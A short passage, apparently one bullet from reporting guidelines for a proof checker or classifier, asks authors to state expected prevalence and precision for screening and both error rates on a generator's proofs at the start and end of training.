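- **The intended use.** For screening, give the expected prevalence and the resulting precision or number of readings. For training, give both rates on the generator's own proofs at the start and the end.
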